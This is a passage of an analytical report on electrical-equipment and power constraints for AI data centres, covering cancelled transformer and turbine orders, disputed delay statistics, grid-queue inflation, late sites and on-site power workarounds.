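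At least one cancelled order for large transformers has been documented, though it was for an offshore wind farm. In May 2025, the Danish energy company Ørsted ended a contract with the South Korean manufacturer Hyosung Heavy Industries for 400 kV transformers and reactors, which help keep the grid's voltage steady. Ørsted had stopped work on Hornsea 4, a 2.4 GW project off the English coast, because of rising costs and other risks. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyosung Heavy Industries' Ultra-High Voltage Power Equipment Supply Deal with Denmark's Orsted* reports that the contract was six months old and that Hyosung had supplied nothing under it.

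Losing the order does not appear to have left Hyosung short of work. In 2026, the company raised its target for new orders that year from 8.4 trillion to 12 trillion won, according to Money Today (2026). The article also quotes an industry executive as saying that manufacturers were already negotiating supply for 2029 and 2030. This suggests that there were plenty of customers for the Hornsea slots, though it doesn't prove that Hyosung resold them.

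There seems to be no public record of a developer cancelling a transformer order for a frontier training site, so no documented case supports the claim that such cancellations hold back frontier training. This is only weak evidence that they never happen, because most purchase contracts are private and an order for a few transformers would rarely be large enough for a manufacturer to announce its loss.

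### When nobody can use the slot

Reallocation is easiest early on, when the buyer has reserved little more than a production slot. It becomes harder once workers have cut the core steel and wound the coils to that buyer's specification. Since few transformers share a design, the manufacturer may have to hold a half-built unit until it finds a customer whose needs match. The Hornsea transformers, for example, would have been a poor match for an American training site because American grids do not use 400 kV.

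A slot can also come free too late for anyone else to use. The next buyer needs approved drawings and materials before production can start, and it may not have a finished foundation for the transformer. If nobody is ready, the factory in the example loses a week of output, which reduces total supply. A factory with a long queue can often avoid this by bringing forward an order that is nearly ready.

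Buyers have started to order equipment earlier in a project. In *I help manage one of the world's most constrained supply chains*, Edmonds (2026) advises customers to order transformers while they are still designing the site. Edmonds runs the North American transformer supply chain at Hitachi Energy, which benefits from early orders. Ordering early can reduce the harm from a cancellation, because an order dropped before the design is final leaves the manufacturer with an open production slot but no half-built machine. However, early orders are also more likely to need changes, and Virginia Transformer Corp charges 30 percent of the price, plus any extra cost, for a change that disrupts its production schedule.

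Standard designs would make equipment from cancelled orders easier to reallocate. If several developers accepted the same 100 MVA transformer, a manufacturer could send a finished unit to another site with little more than new paperwork.

### Duplicate orders and surplus reservations

Some orders in the queue may never lead to a delivery. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that analysts suspect buyers of booking the same capacity with several suppliers, intending to keep whichever comes first. It adds that some utilities pay to reserve slots long before anyone has approved the project. Both practices are hard to measure from outside, because a duplicate order looks like any other until the buyer cancels it.

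If 300 of the 1,500 orders in the larger example were duplicates, manufacturers would quote a wait of 36 months, although the 1,200 transformers that buyers want would take only about 29 months to build. The longer quote may lead other buyers to place duplicate orders too. On terms like Virginia Transformer Corp's, cancelling a duplicate costs at least 30 percent of the price, so duplicate ordering probably makes more sense when a buyer can hold a slot for 10 or 15 percent.

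Published figures do not always show how much of a queue consists of reservations. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had 83 GW of gas turbines on its books, of which 40 GW was firm backlog and 43 GW was slot reservations (GE Vernova, 2026). In the last quarter of that year, reservations grew by 14 GW and firm backlog by 7 GW. A customer can usually cancel a reservation more cheaply than a purchase contract, though many reservations will become orders and they are not necessarily duplicates.

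The largest documented cancellation linked to AI data centres involved surplus gas turbines reserved by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group developing a site in Ohio for OpenAI. SoftBank had reserved over 13 GW of turbines, about 50 percent more than it needed, according to UA.News' *SoftBank lost more than $3 billion on gas turbine orders*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Peter Gardett, who runs the energy firm Noreva, told TechCrunch that reserving too many was effectively the only way to get turbines sooner.

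In November 2026, SoftBank reported a loss of $3.73 billion from changing these arrangements. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) attributes $2.85 billion of the loss to non-refundable advances and $880 million to contract changes and settlements. SoftBank may recover up to $2.1 billion over ten years through rebates if it buys more equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*, SoftBank's chief financial officer denied Elon Musk's claim that the company had defaulted on its orders.

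The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“赌徒”孙正义，弃牌了？* (2026), reports that SoftBank cut nearly 30 percent of its reservations and orders. That would reduce 13 GW to about 9.2 GW, the planned capacity of the gas plant at the Ohio site, so SoftBank seems to have given up its surplus and kept enough turbines for the plant. The $2.85 billion of lost advances is also about 30 percent of the $9.48 billion SoftBank had paid by the end of September, so it may have forfeited nearly everything it paid on the cancelled share.

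Those payments were much larger than normal reservation fees. Tom's Hardware puts the usual fee at tens of millions of dollars per GW, whereas SoftBank had paid about $730 million per GW if all the money was for the 13 GW of turbines. Some of it must have gone towards firm orders, which would also explain why SoftBank had to negotiate settlements on top of the advances it lost.

The cancellation may well help other buyers. It would free nearly 4 GW of turbines, or about three weeks of world output if global capacity is 60 to 70 GW a year, as ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports. Developers waiting for turbines would move up the queue slightly, while SoftBank would pay for capacity it had decided not to use. More cancellations like this would shorten the queue and give manufacturers a clearer picture of real demand before they decide whether to expand.

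## How much data-centre capacity has been delayed or cancelled, and why

Since April 2026, news outlets have repeated the claim that about half of the US data centres planned for that year are late or cancelled. It comes from a forecast of worldwide delays by a firm that knew of only nine cancelled projects. Many data centres do open late, but electrical equipment is seldom the only cause.

### What Sightline Climate counted

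Sightline Climate, a market research firm, published its first data-centre outlook on 24 February 2026 (Wang 2026, *Data center outlook*). The firm was tracking 777 sites of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, with a total capacity of 190 GW. Developers had promised at least 16 GW of this for 2026, in about 140 projects. Roughly 5 GW was under construction, and there was no visible progress on the other 11 GW. Sightline expected that 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW would not be finished by the end of the year.

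These figures are global, according to Sightline Climate's press release (2026), although most of the construction was in the United States (Latitude Media, 2026). The forecast is based partly on results from 2025, when 26 percent of what developers had promised came late. Wang reports this as a share of capacity and Latitude Media as a share of 110 projects, so one of them has probably mislabelled it.

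Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline's database contained nine cancelled projects, which is about 1 percent if all nine were among the 777. The true number may have been higher, because developers have little reason to announce that they have given up on a site.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with the amount of capacity under construction. If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW were late, 8 to 11 GW would open on time, but only 5 GW was under construction with ten months of the year left. Unless Sightline had missed some building sites, at least 3 GW would have to be started and finished in those ten months, and Wang puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months.

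### How the claim changed

Reports mentioned possible cancellations from the first day, when *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) said that about a third of the data centres due in 2026 would open late or might never open. On 1 April, Bloomberg published an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) relayed its claim that developers would probably delay or cancel nearly half of the projects planned for the year. This was a larger change, since a global range of 30 to 50 percent had become "nearly half" of American projects, with cancellations included.

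Bloomberg had a separate US figure from Sightline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026), developers expected to open about 12 GW in 2026, and about a third of that was under construction. Bloomberg gave the shortage of transformers, switchgear and batteries as one major reason for the delays. Sightline had also blamed a lack of power and local opposition, but these received less attention in a story about Chinese parts.

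Later headlines made stronger claims. The Tom's Hardware headline put the forecast in the past tense, though the article still called it a projection. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* gave planned capacity as "12-16GW", which merges the American and global totals. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, applied the global forecast to the United States and gave the capacity with no visible progress as 16 GW instead of 11 GW.

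Sightline's founders explain in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* (Zou and Taylor) that they have renamed the company Currence. On 27 July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported Currence's findings as recent, but they match Sightline's February figures, including the 5 GW under construction. Readers unaware of the name change could easily think that two firms had reached the same result.

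By October, the headline of Stacker's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) no longer mentioned the year and referred to nearly half of "all planned projects". Half of all the capacity Sightline tracked would be 95 GW, but the firm's own forecast was 8 GW at most.

Semafor's April item also mentions a slowdown in new capacity at the end of 2025. This probably refers to Wood Mackenzie's finding, described in Munis (2026), that developers proposed 25 GW of new projects in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. Although proposals slowed, the supply of finished data centres in North America's main markets was still growing, by 36 percent according to figures from the property firm CBRE in Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026).

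### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis disputed the claim on two grounds. They argued first that Sightline's total was a poor measure of what the industry was building. Using satellite images, they found that the two largest cloud companies had more than 5 GW under construction between them, excluding sites that other developers were building. They inferred that Sightline mostly tracks large, publicly announced projects, which are also the most likely to be delayed.

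Their other objection was that most of the "delayed" capacity never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. In June 2025, for example, APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. Cloudburst, a Texas developer, planned a 1.2 GW campus but intended to open only 50 MW of it in 2026, yet some public estimates count all 1.2 GW as due that year. That error adds 1,150 MW to the planned total and later to the delayed total, which is almost a tenth of the 12 GW that Bloomberg reported for the whole country.

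SemiAnalysis puts speculative projects like these in 2028 or later. In six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1 percent for sites that hyperscalers build themselves in North America, and by less than 5 percent for colocation (data centres leased to tenants). This shows that SemiAnalysis had not learned of many new delays, but the forecast could still be wrong. Knuhtsen and colleagues also say that they successfully predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. In June, that date was still six months away, so their prediction could only have matched CoreWeave's own guidance.

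Both firms sell data and neither publishes its full dataset, so an outsider can't check how many of Sightline's 140 projects appear in SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. The two may disagree less than the tone of the rebuttal suggests, because Sightline measured how far announcements run ahead of construction, while SemiAnalysis forecast how much capacity serious developers would finish. The capacity they finish matters more for the supply of training sites.

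Other estimates are also based on announcements, so they don't settle the dispute. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, expects about half of 250 large projects announced worldwide between 2021 and 2024 to open late or not at all. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that 35 to 40 percent of announced global capacity is at risk of delay or cancellation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global data centre buildout to slow, cancellations to rise*.

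### What developers built in 2026

The best test would be to compare the data centres that opened in 2026 with those that developers had promised, but there seems to be no public count of this kind, and the year was not over when the latest figures appeared in November. Several other measures show how fast capacity has grown. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) reports figures for hyperscalers from the research firm DatacenterHawk. Asianet Newsable (2026) covers the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centres. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* uses satellite images to count American sites of all kinds.

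| Measure | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity hyperscalers own, worldwide | InfoCom | 30 GW (2025) | 39 GW (2026) |
| Capacity hyperscalers lease, worldwide | InfoCom | 37 GW (2025) | 52 GW (2026) |
| 93 purpose-built AI sites, worldwide | Asianet Newsable | about 1.7 GW (September 2024) | 17 GW (September 2026) |
| Operating data centres, United States | Cleanview | – | 65 GW |
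| Data centres under construction, United States | Cleanview | – | 58 GW |

The 9 GW rise in hyperscaler-owned capacity is probably the closest measure here of finished buildings. Their leased capacity rose by more, but it may include buildings still under construction, because tenants often sign leases before completion.

The IEA's sites are the most relevant to AI training. If their capacity grew at a steady rate over the two years, it was about 5.4 GW in September 2025 and rose by 11 to 12 GW over the next twelve months, to 17 GW. By comparison, Axios reports that the data centres in Sightline's database added nearly 6 GW in 2025, which was a record. The IEA infers each site's capacity, so the 17 GW is an estimate of what the sites could use, not a measurement of what they draw. It expects them to reach about 50 GW when complete. At 11 to 12 GW a year, the remaining 33 GW would take almost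 three years.

Cleanview's figures also provide a rough check on Sightline's 5 GW. American developers started 38 GW in the twelve months before November 2026, and 58 GW was then under construction. At least 20 GW must have been under construction for more than a year, including in February. Some of it was not due until 2027 or later, so not all of it belongs in a count of 2026 projects. The difference still lends some support to SemiAnalysis's complaint that Sightline missed a lot of construction.

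### Why grid queues overstate demand

Interconnection requests (applications to connect to the grid) are an even worse guide to future construction than announcements. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator ERCOT was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, over 87 percent of it for data centres. By comparison, Texas's record peak demand is about 85 GW.

Much of the excess comes from developers who apply for power in several places at once. Latitude Media describes them pursuing many projects in parallel to see which one clears local rules and secures electricity soonest. If a developer wants a single 500 MW site and applies in five places, the queues show 2,500 MW. When it chooses one site and withdraws the other four applications, 2,000 MW disappears from the queues. This can look like a wave of cancellations even though the developer is building everything it meant to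 build.

Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the Texas requests as "phantom" data-centre demand. If they are right, about 46 GW of real data-centre requests remain, still more than half of the state's record peak demand. Speculative applications slowed after a Texas law required evidence of site control and a study fee of at least $100,000. The IEA finds that planned data-centre capacity in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas far exceeds the peak demand that the grids there can support, and it does not expect developers to build all of it.

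### Three late sites

Individual sites show more clearly what causes delays. SemiAnalysis has documented three of them in detail from company statements, satellite images and public filings.

At the Nebius campus in New Jersey, slow installation caused more of the delay than late suppliers did. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data centre in the United States. It promised 25 MW by July 2025, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up very quickly, but installing the power and cooling equipment took much longer. In mid-December, workers were still installing the chillers for the second 25 MW, so only about a quarter of the promised 100 MW was running. The first 50 MW still took less than a year, which is fast for the industry.

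Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, ran late for several reasons. The company planned to start delivering capacity to CoreWeave by mid-2025. It then expanded the site by 70 MW, which led to permit problems, and it had to redesign parts of the site when NVIDIA's GB200 system changed. By mid-2025, the company was also blaming weather and construction. In late October, two months before the deadline for 250 MW, a satellite image showed several buildings without chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion contributed. If so, the explosion is the clearest link to grid equipment in any of the three cases, but they give no evidence of how much delay it caused.

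The delay to Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is the most serious because the campus is part of Stargate, the building programme backed by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The plan was to power the campus from two on-site gas plants. The application for each plant proposed an emissions limit just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They postponed their decision from April to July 2026 and ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments.

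In late April, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed a new pipeline for 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, enough to generate about 2.4 GW at 50 percent efficiency. In March, the state's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Federal staff then objected that the pipeline company lacked a clearance for historic sites, and in May they opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029, but Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027.

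Turbine availability did affect the New Mexico plans. The application for one gas plant left the choice between two turbine models open, "depending on availability for purchase". But Oracle could not have run the turbines even if it had owned them all, because it had no permit and no gas supply.

### Cancelled leases and cancelled proposals

Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) suggests that Microsoft may have cancelled leases in 2025 partly to limit the strain on local grids. The cancelled leases covered a couple of hundred megawatts, less than 1 percent of the 52 GW that hyperscalers now lease.

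An owner who loses a tenant can usually find another. Only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets CBRE tracks was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Tenants leased a record 18 GW worldwide in the third quarter, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). Microsoft is still expanding, and Cleanview lists a 450 MW building for the company in Abilene, Texas, among the projects that started construction in October.

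Local opposition has become a much larger cause of cancellations since Sightline counted nine. The research firm Relae found that opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments rejected seven and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae values the 16 projects at $64 billion. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion.

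Heatmap Pro's total is about twice as high. The firm counts about $130 billion of cancelled investment in the same quarter and at least $260 billion in the year to the end of September, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). It considers this an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per GW, $260 billion would pay for about 7 GW of data centres. If the announced budgets cover only land, buildings and utility works, at $12 billion per GW, the same sum would pay for nearly 22 GW. Either amount is large compared with the 38 GW that American developers started in a year. However, most of these projects were still proposals and had probably ordered no equipment. Both counts also include only projects that met local opposition, so they don't measure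 how many developers gave up because they couldn't get a transformer.

It's too early to tell whether opposition is slowing construction overall. Cleanview found that construction starts fell from 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026 to 8.4 GW in the third, then recovered, with 4.6 GW in October alone. A proposal that a county rejects today might not have broken ground for another year, so any effect on construction may come later.

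### Who waits, and for what

Sightline's analyst Olivia Wang told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers, which fits SemiAnalysis's finding that forecasts for hyperscalers' own sites had barely moved. Large companies can order equipment before they choose a site, hold land in several places and pay more for early delivery. Established developers still have some delays. About a quarter of the nearly 5 GW that QTS has announced since January 2024 was promised by the end of 2025 but was still under construction in February 2026.

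The hyperscaler figures understate how exposed frontier developers are to delays, because these developers also rent sites from newcomers. Nscale, whose project in Loughton ran into a grid delay, started work on a 720 MW building for Anthropic in West Virginia in October. If the building opens late, Anthropic will have less capacity than it planned for, even if every hyperscaler finishes on time.

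Electrical equipment is one cause of delay among several, and probably not the largest. Bernstein puts the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, Frankfurt and London at three to four years, compared with 80 to 100 weeks for high-voltage transformers and switchgear. Even with Wood Mackenzie's longer average of 128 weeks for a power transformer, a developer who ordered equipment and applied for a connection on the same day would get the equipment first. Part of the wait for a connection may be for equipment, though, since utilities need transformers and breakers to expand the grid.

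Chip shortages may matter as much as shortages of electrical equipment. The IEA names advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as the main supply bottlenecks and expects them to last for years, but the findings reported by Asianet Newsable do not rank them. A site with full power and too few chips can look finished in a satellite image. Wang cites shortages of workers, which might partly explain the slow installation in New Jersey, but none of these sources estimates how much capacity is late for lack of electricians.

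Counts of delays probably also understate the effect of equipment shortages, because they only include sites that miss an announced date. A developer who knows that a transformer takes two and a half years to arrive can announce a later opening or a smaller site and then open on schedule, so trackers will record no delay even though the shortage held the project back. However, Sightline found that developers who had signed power and equipment contracts early were bringing capacity online rapidly, so a long lead time need not delay a site if its developer can afford to order years ahead.

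## How developers get round the wait for grid equipment

A developer that didn't order equipment years ahead can generate power on site, take over an existing grid connection or look beyond the usual suppliers. In a typical case, the gain from starting a year earlier almost covers a lifetime of higher electricity costs. But new large gas turbines now take longer to arrive than large power transformers, and the faster options still need some electrical equipment.

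### Gas turbines and engines

Early off-grid data centres often run on natural gas because it supplies power around the clock, according to a law firm's study described in T&D World's *Report Examines Impact of AI Growth on U.S. Power Network*. The heavy-duty turbines in power stations can each produce 300 MW or more. Aeroderivative turbines, which use the core of an aircraft engine, are small enough to travel on trailers.

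A buyer who orders a large turbine now will probably wait about five years, according to Utility Dive, or six according to Wood Mackenzie. Utility Dive puts the wait for a small turbine at 18 to 36 months. Power transformers take two and a half to three years, and Bernstein puts the wait for a grid connection in the busiest markets at three to four years. A developer with no turbine on order would therefore usually get power sooner by joining the grid queue than by ordering a large turbine.

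The queue for gas turbines is still growing. Annual demand has passed 100 GW, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Foley & Lardner, a law firm, puts global manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year. If both figures are right, each year of orders adds about six months to the wait. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 by July. Its orders and reservations had reached 122 GW by October, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*. The company plans to build 30 GW a year by 2030, and even at that rate would need about four years to clear its queue.

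Price is less of an obstacle. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kW by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. It estimates that turbines make up 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which also uses the turbine's waste heat. That implies $2 billion to $3 billion per GW for the whole plant, compared with Epoch AI's $38 billion per GW for a data centre and its computing equipment. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* finds that energy infrastructure for a gigawatt site costs about as much as constructing the data centre. RAND's energy estimate may be higher than the plant cost above partly because it includes the present value of the cost of powering the site.

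Smaller machines save more time. Reciprocating engines, which are large piston engines that drive generators, took one to three years to arrive, compared with two to four for large turbines, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. The engines can emit more pollution per unit of electricity, which makes an air permit harder to get. Aeroderivative turbines are also becoming scarce. Tom's Hardware's *turbine shortage threatens ai datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* reports that manufacturers were scheduling many new orders for 2028 to 2030.

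At least two of OpenAI's sites use or plan to use gas. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) cite a July 2025 report that OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, would use gas turbines for additional power. They expect rented turbines and spare capacity to help other developers in the near term, until further construction uses them up.

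GE Vernova has a contract to supply slightly less than 8 GW of equipment to a much larger site in Ohio, which SoftBank is developing for OpenAI. The company has collected more than half the price, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, an automated summary of remarks by its chief executive. Shipments will not increase much until 2028 and 2029. At this scale, a developer that generates its own power may wait as long as one that applies for a grid connection.

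### Fuel cells and batteries

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Their low emissions can make permits easier to get, which is probably why Oracle switched to them for its New Mexico campus. They come in small units, so a site can start with some and add more later. They still need a gas supply. It is hard to say how much time they save in general, because manufacturers' delivery times and prices are less well documented than those for turbines.

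Batteries store power but do not generate it. The standard battery system in Newkirk and colleagues' study delivers 60 MW for four hours. The 216 MW site in the earlier example would need 22 of these to run for a day, and then another power source to recharge them. Batteries are more useful alongside solar panels or a grid connection that is too small at busy times. They also make a developer more dependent on Chinese suppliers.

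The cost of on-site power depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. According to the law firm's study, hyperscale AI operations need power 99.999 percent of the time, which allows less than six minutes a year without it. Newkirk and colleagues find that the value of extra computing justifies paying for 99 percent reliability at nearly every location they tested, but not for 99.9 percent or more at any of them. They consider only training, which can resume from a saved state after an interruption. A training site may therefore need fewer spare generators and batteries than a data centre that answers users' requests.

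### Reused connections and other sources of equipment

Developers may save the most time by choosing a site that already has a grid connection, such as a retired power station or factory, which can come with transmission lines and a working substation. Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, call using existing assets the most practical near-term way to add or sustain generating capacity. RAND's *Assessing the Energy Potential of Artificial Intelligence Data Center Sites* (2026) compares 22 locations and finds that the best ones tend to have stronger existing infrastructure. They include a Stargate site and the Pantex Plant, a US nuclear weapons facility.

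The number of such sites is limited, and developers have to compete for them. The equipment may also need changes. A power station's connection was designed to send power out, so the utility has to check whether the grid can deliver the same amount to the site. The developer still has to buy switchgear and transformers for its own buildings.

Some developers refurbish old equipment or try to make components themselves, but Techstrong.it reports that this helps only partly. Buying a used transformer avoids the wait for a factory to build one, but the transformer has to match the site's voltages and is more likely to fail. With the optimistic lifetimes in Yao and Dvorkin's model, a 30-year-old transformer has a 24 percent chance of failing within ten years, against less than 0.1 percent for a new one. Refurbishment should reduce that risk, but a developer whose old transformer fails may still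 have to wait for a new one.

Prefabricated electrical rooms save time during installation. A factory installs switchgear, batteries and controls in a steel enclosure and tests them together, so workers on site mainly have to set the room in place and connect the cables. This would have been most useful at a site like the Nebius campus in New Jersey, where installation took longer than planned. Prefabrication doesn't shorten the wait for switchgear unless the supplier holds stock. Developers also have to settle the layout early, so a later change, such as Core Scientific's redesign for new NVIDIA hardware, could cost more.

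American buyers can reach more factories by ordering from foreign suppliers. American imports of transformers, switchgear and batteries for data centres exceeded $70 billion in 2025, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America. The coalition campaigns for domestic producers, so it has an interest in presenting these imports as a danger. Still, a developer that relies on imports could lose its supplier because of a tariff or an import ban.

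### What a year's earlier start is worth

Newkirk and colleagues estimate how much money the time saved by on-site power is worth. Their model simulates the training load, cooling and power supply hour by hour at 4,317 locations in the continental United States. They use it to compare a grid connection with three off-grid systems: gas turbines with diesel backup, and two versions of solar panels with batteries. One solar version distributes alternating current (AC) around the site, as data centres normally do, and the other distributes direct current (DC).

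The model looks for the cheapest design that delivers power at least 99 percent of the time. It then adds the value of the computing that the developer forgoes while the power supply is under construction:

**speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (construction cost + running cost + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered**

The model discounts costs and electricity at 7 percent a year. It values lost computing at $2.40 per GPU for each idle hour, the market price of renting an H100. The table shows how long each option takes in the model and where it is cheapest for a site with 100,000 GPUs.

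| Power supply | Assumed time to build or connect | Share of locations where cheapest | Share if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries with DC | 2 years | 85% | 56% |
| On-site gas | about 4 years | almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | 15% | 9% |

In an example from Texas, a site with a peak demand of 131 MW loses $2.1 billion of computing for each year of delay (100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.40). Solar power with batteries and DC costs $0.27 per kWh in West Texas, while the paper's grid price for Houston is $0.055. Newkirk and colleagues value a difference of 6.2 cents per kWh at $570 million over the life of this site, so a difference of 21.5 cents comes to about $2.0 billion. That is slightly more than the value of the first year of computing, which is about $1.8 billion when discounted in the same way.

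Starting one year earlier would therefore pay for about 90 percent of the extra cost of electricity over the life of the site. This fits the model's result that the grid is still the cheapest option in East Texas, where a connection takes three years. If the connection took five years, solar power would let the site start three years earlier, which would be worth about $5 billion, well above the extra cost of electricity.

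The model probably sets the value of lost computing too high for many developers, because it counts the full rental price for every idle hour, as if the developer had bought its GPUs before construction began. A developer that orders chips to arrive when the power does loses only the profit it would have made in the meantime. This matters because at half the locations, DC solar beats the grid only if a GPU-hour is worth more than about $1.61. For a company racing to train a frontier model, however, an hour of computing may be worth far more than the rental price.

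The model understates the cost of grid power because it leaves out new substations and transmission lines. It also assumes that turbines arrive in three years, which is shorter than the current wait. Its estimate of the time to connect to the grid is less certain, because it is based on queues for new power stations rather than for large users.

The two-year estimate for solar power depends on easy access to land and equipment. A large site needs hundreds to thousands of acres of panels. Newkirk and colleagues also assume mature supply chains for DC equipment, but acknowledge that some of these do not yet exist at scale and that some protection equipment is not yet on the market. An AC version would avoid this problem and take the same two years in the model, but its electricity costs about 6 cents more per kWh in the Texas example.

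### RAND's case that equipment dependence remains

RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (June 2026) argues that developers who leave the grid still face the equipment shortage, because they need many of the same components. It lists 220 components that supply power to frontier AI data centres: 61 for grid generation, 52 for grid transmission and 107 for on-site systems, of which 44 are for backup power.

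RAND then scored the critical components with its vulnerability index, which also reflects how many importers handle a component and whether imports are falling. Generation equipment was generally more vulnerable than transmission equipment, apparently because it is more specialised and some of its key parts have fewer producers. The most vulnerable grid components included gas turbines, steam turbines, solar panel parts and batteries. The most vulnerable on-site components included medium-voltage cables and switchboards.

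The scores are a rough guide because they rely heavily on trade statistics. For example, RAND used the customs code for drilling and production platforms to represent geothermal wells, although importers probably bring in most wells in parts. Import figures also give little information about equipment made in the United States. In *Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*, Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and Andujar Lugo describe similar indicators as a way to decide what to investigate, not as proof of a shortage. They find three types of equipment for which one supplier provided over 95 percent of American imports in 2025: nuclear reactors, production well equipment and hydraulic turbines. Few training sites will use any of these before 2030.

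RAND also modelled the effect of further supply delays. In its illustrative scenarios, which are not forecasts, disruptions to grid-side generation equipment reduce available capacity by 7 to 31 percent by 2030, compared with no additional delay. The loss in the on-site scenario is about 8 percent, near the low end of that range, but that scenario covers only batteries. A site running on gas would also be exposed to a shortage of turbines, so the result doesn't show that leaving the grid is safer.

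Whether RAND's argument holds depends on which equipment each response avoids and which it still requires.

| Response | What it can avoid | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines and engines | High-voltage substation, while off the grid | Turbines or engines, medium-voltage transformers, switchgear |
| Fuel cells | The same substation, and turbines | Fuel cells, power converters, switchgear |
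| Batteries | Part of a larger grid connection | Battery cells, converters, a source of power |
| Solar and batteries with DC | High-voltage substation, turbines, AC transformers | Solar panels, battery cells, DC protection equipment |
| Existing grid connection | New lines and possibly a new substation | Switchgear and transformers for the buildings |
| Refurbished transformers | Wait for a production slot | Replacement parts such as bushings and tap changers |
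| Prefabricated rooms | Some installation work on site | The same switchgear and transformers |
| Foreign suppliers | Queues at domestic factories | The same equipment from abroad |

The argument holds for all eight workarounds in that none removes the need for equipment. It is strongest for large gas turbines, because the developer replaces a wait of about three years with one of five years, and weakest for existing connections, where the hardest equipment to obtain may already be in place.

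Small gas turbines or engines could save a developer a year or more, even though it would still depend on several equipment suppliers. In Newkirk and colleagues' design, a transformer raises the generator's output to 34,500 volts to distribute it around the site, and smaller transformers lower the voltage again at the buildings. The site needs no transformer at transmission voltage, and medium-voltage switchgear usually arrives within a year. Most such sites will eventually need a substation, but they can train models while they wait for it.

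On-site power can also lengthen the wait for other sites that need a grid connection, because utilities need turbines from the same factories to supply new customers. Data-centre operators make up only about 20 percent of GE Vernova's roughly 100 buyers of gas equipment, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, but the contract for SoftBank's Ohio site alone accounts for about one-fifteenth of all the gas turbine capacity that GE Vernova has on order or reserved.

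## What orders, permits and grid applications reveal about a site

A developer leaves records with public agencies, utilities and suppliers whether it waits for a grid connection or generates its own power. Together, these records can show where a large site is and roughly how much power it will need, often a year or more before it opens. They reveal much less about who will use the computers and for what.

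### Traces from land purchase to power draw

The table gives the usual order, but some buyers now reserve a production slot before they have a location. Several of the times are rough estimates or come from a single case.

| Trace | Who holds the record | Time before operation | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | County land registry | Four years or more at some sites | Location, and the buyer or its shell company |
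| Interconnection request | Utility or grid operator | Three to four years in busy markets | Power wanted, planned date, applicant |
| Transformer or turbine order | Buyer and manufacturer | About two and a half years for a transformer, five for a large turbine | Capacity, delivery date, buyer |
| Air permit application | Environmental agency | A year or more | Number and size of generators, address, applicant |
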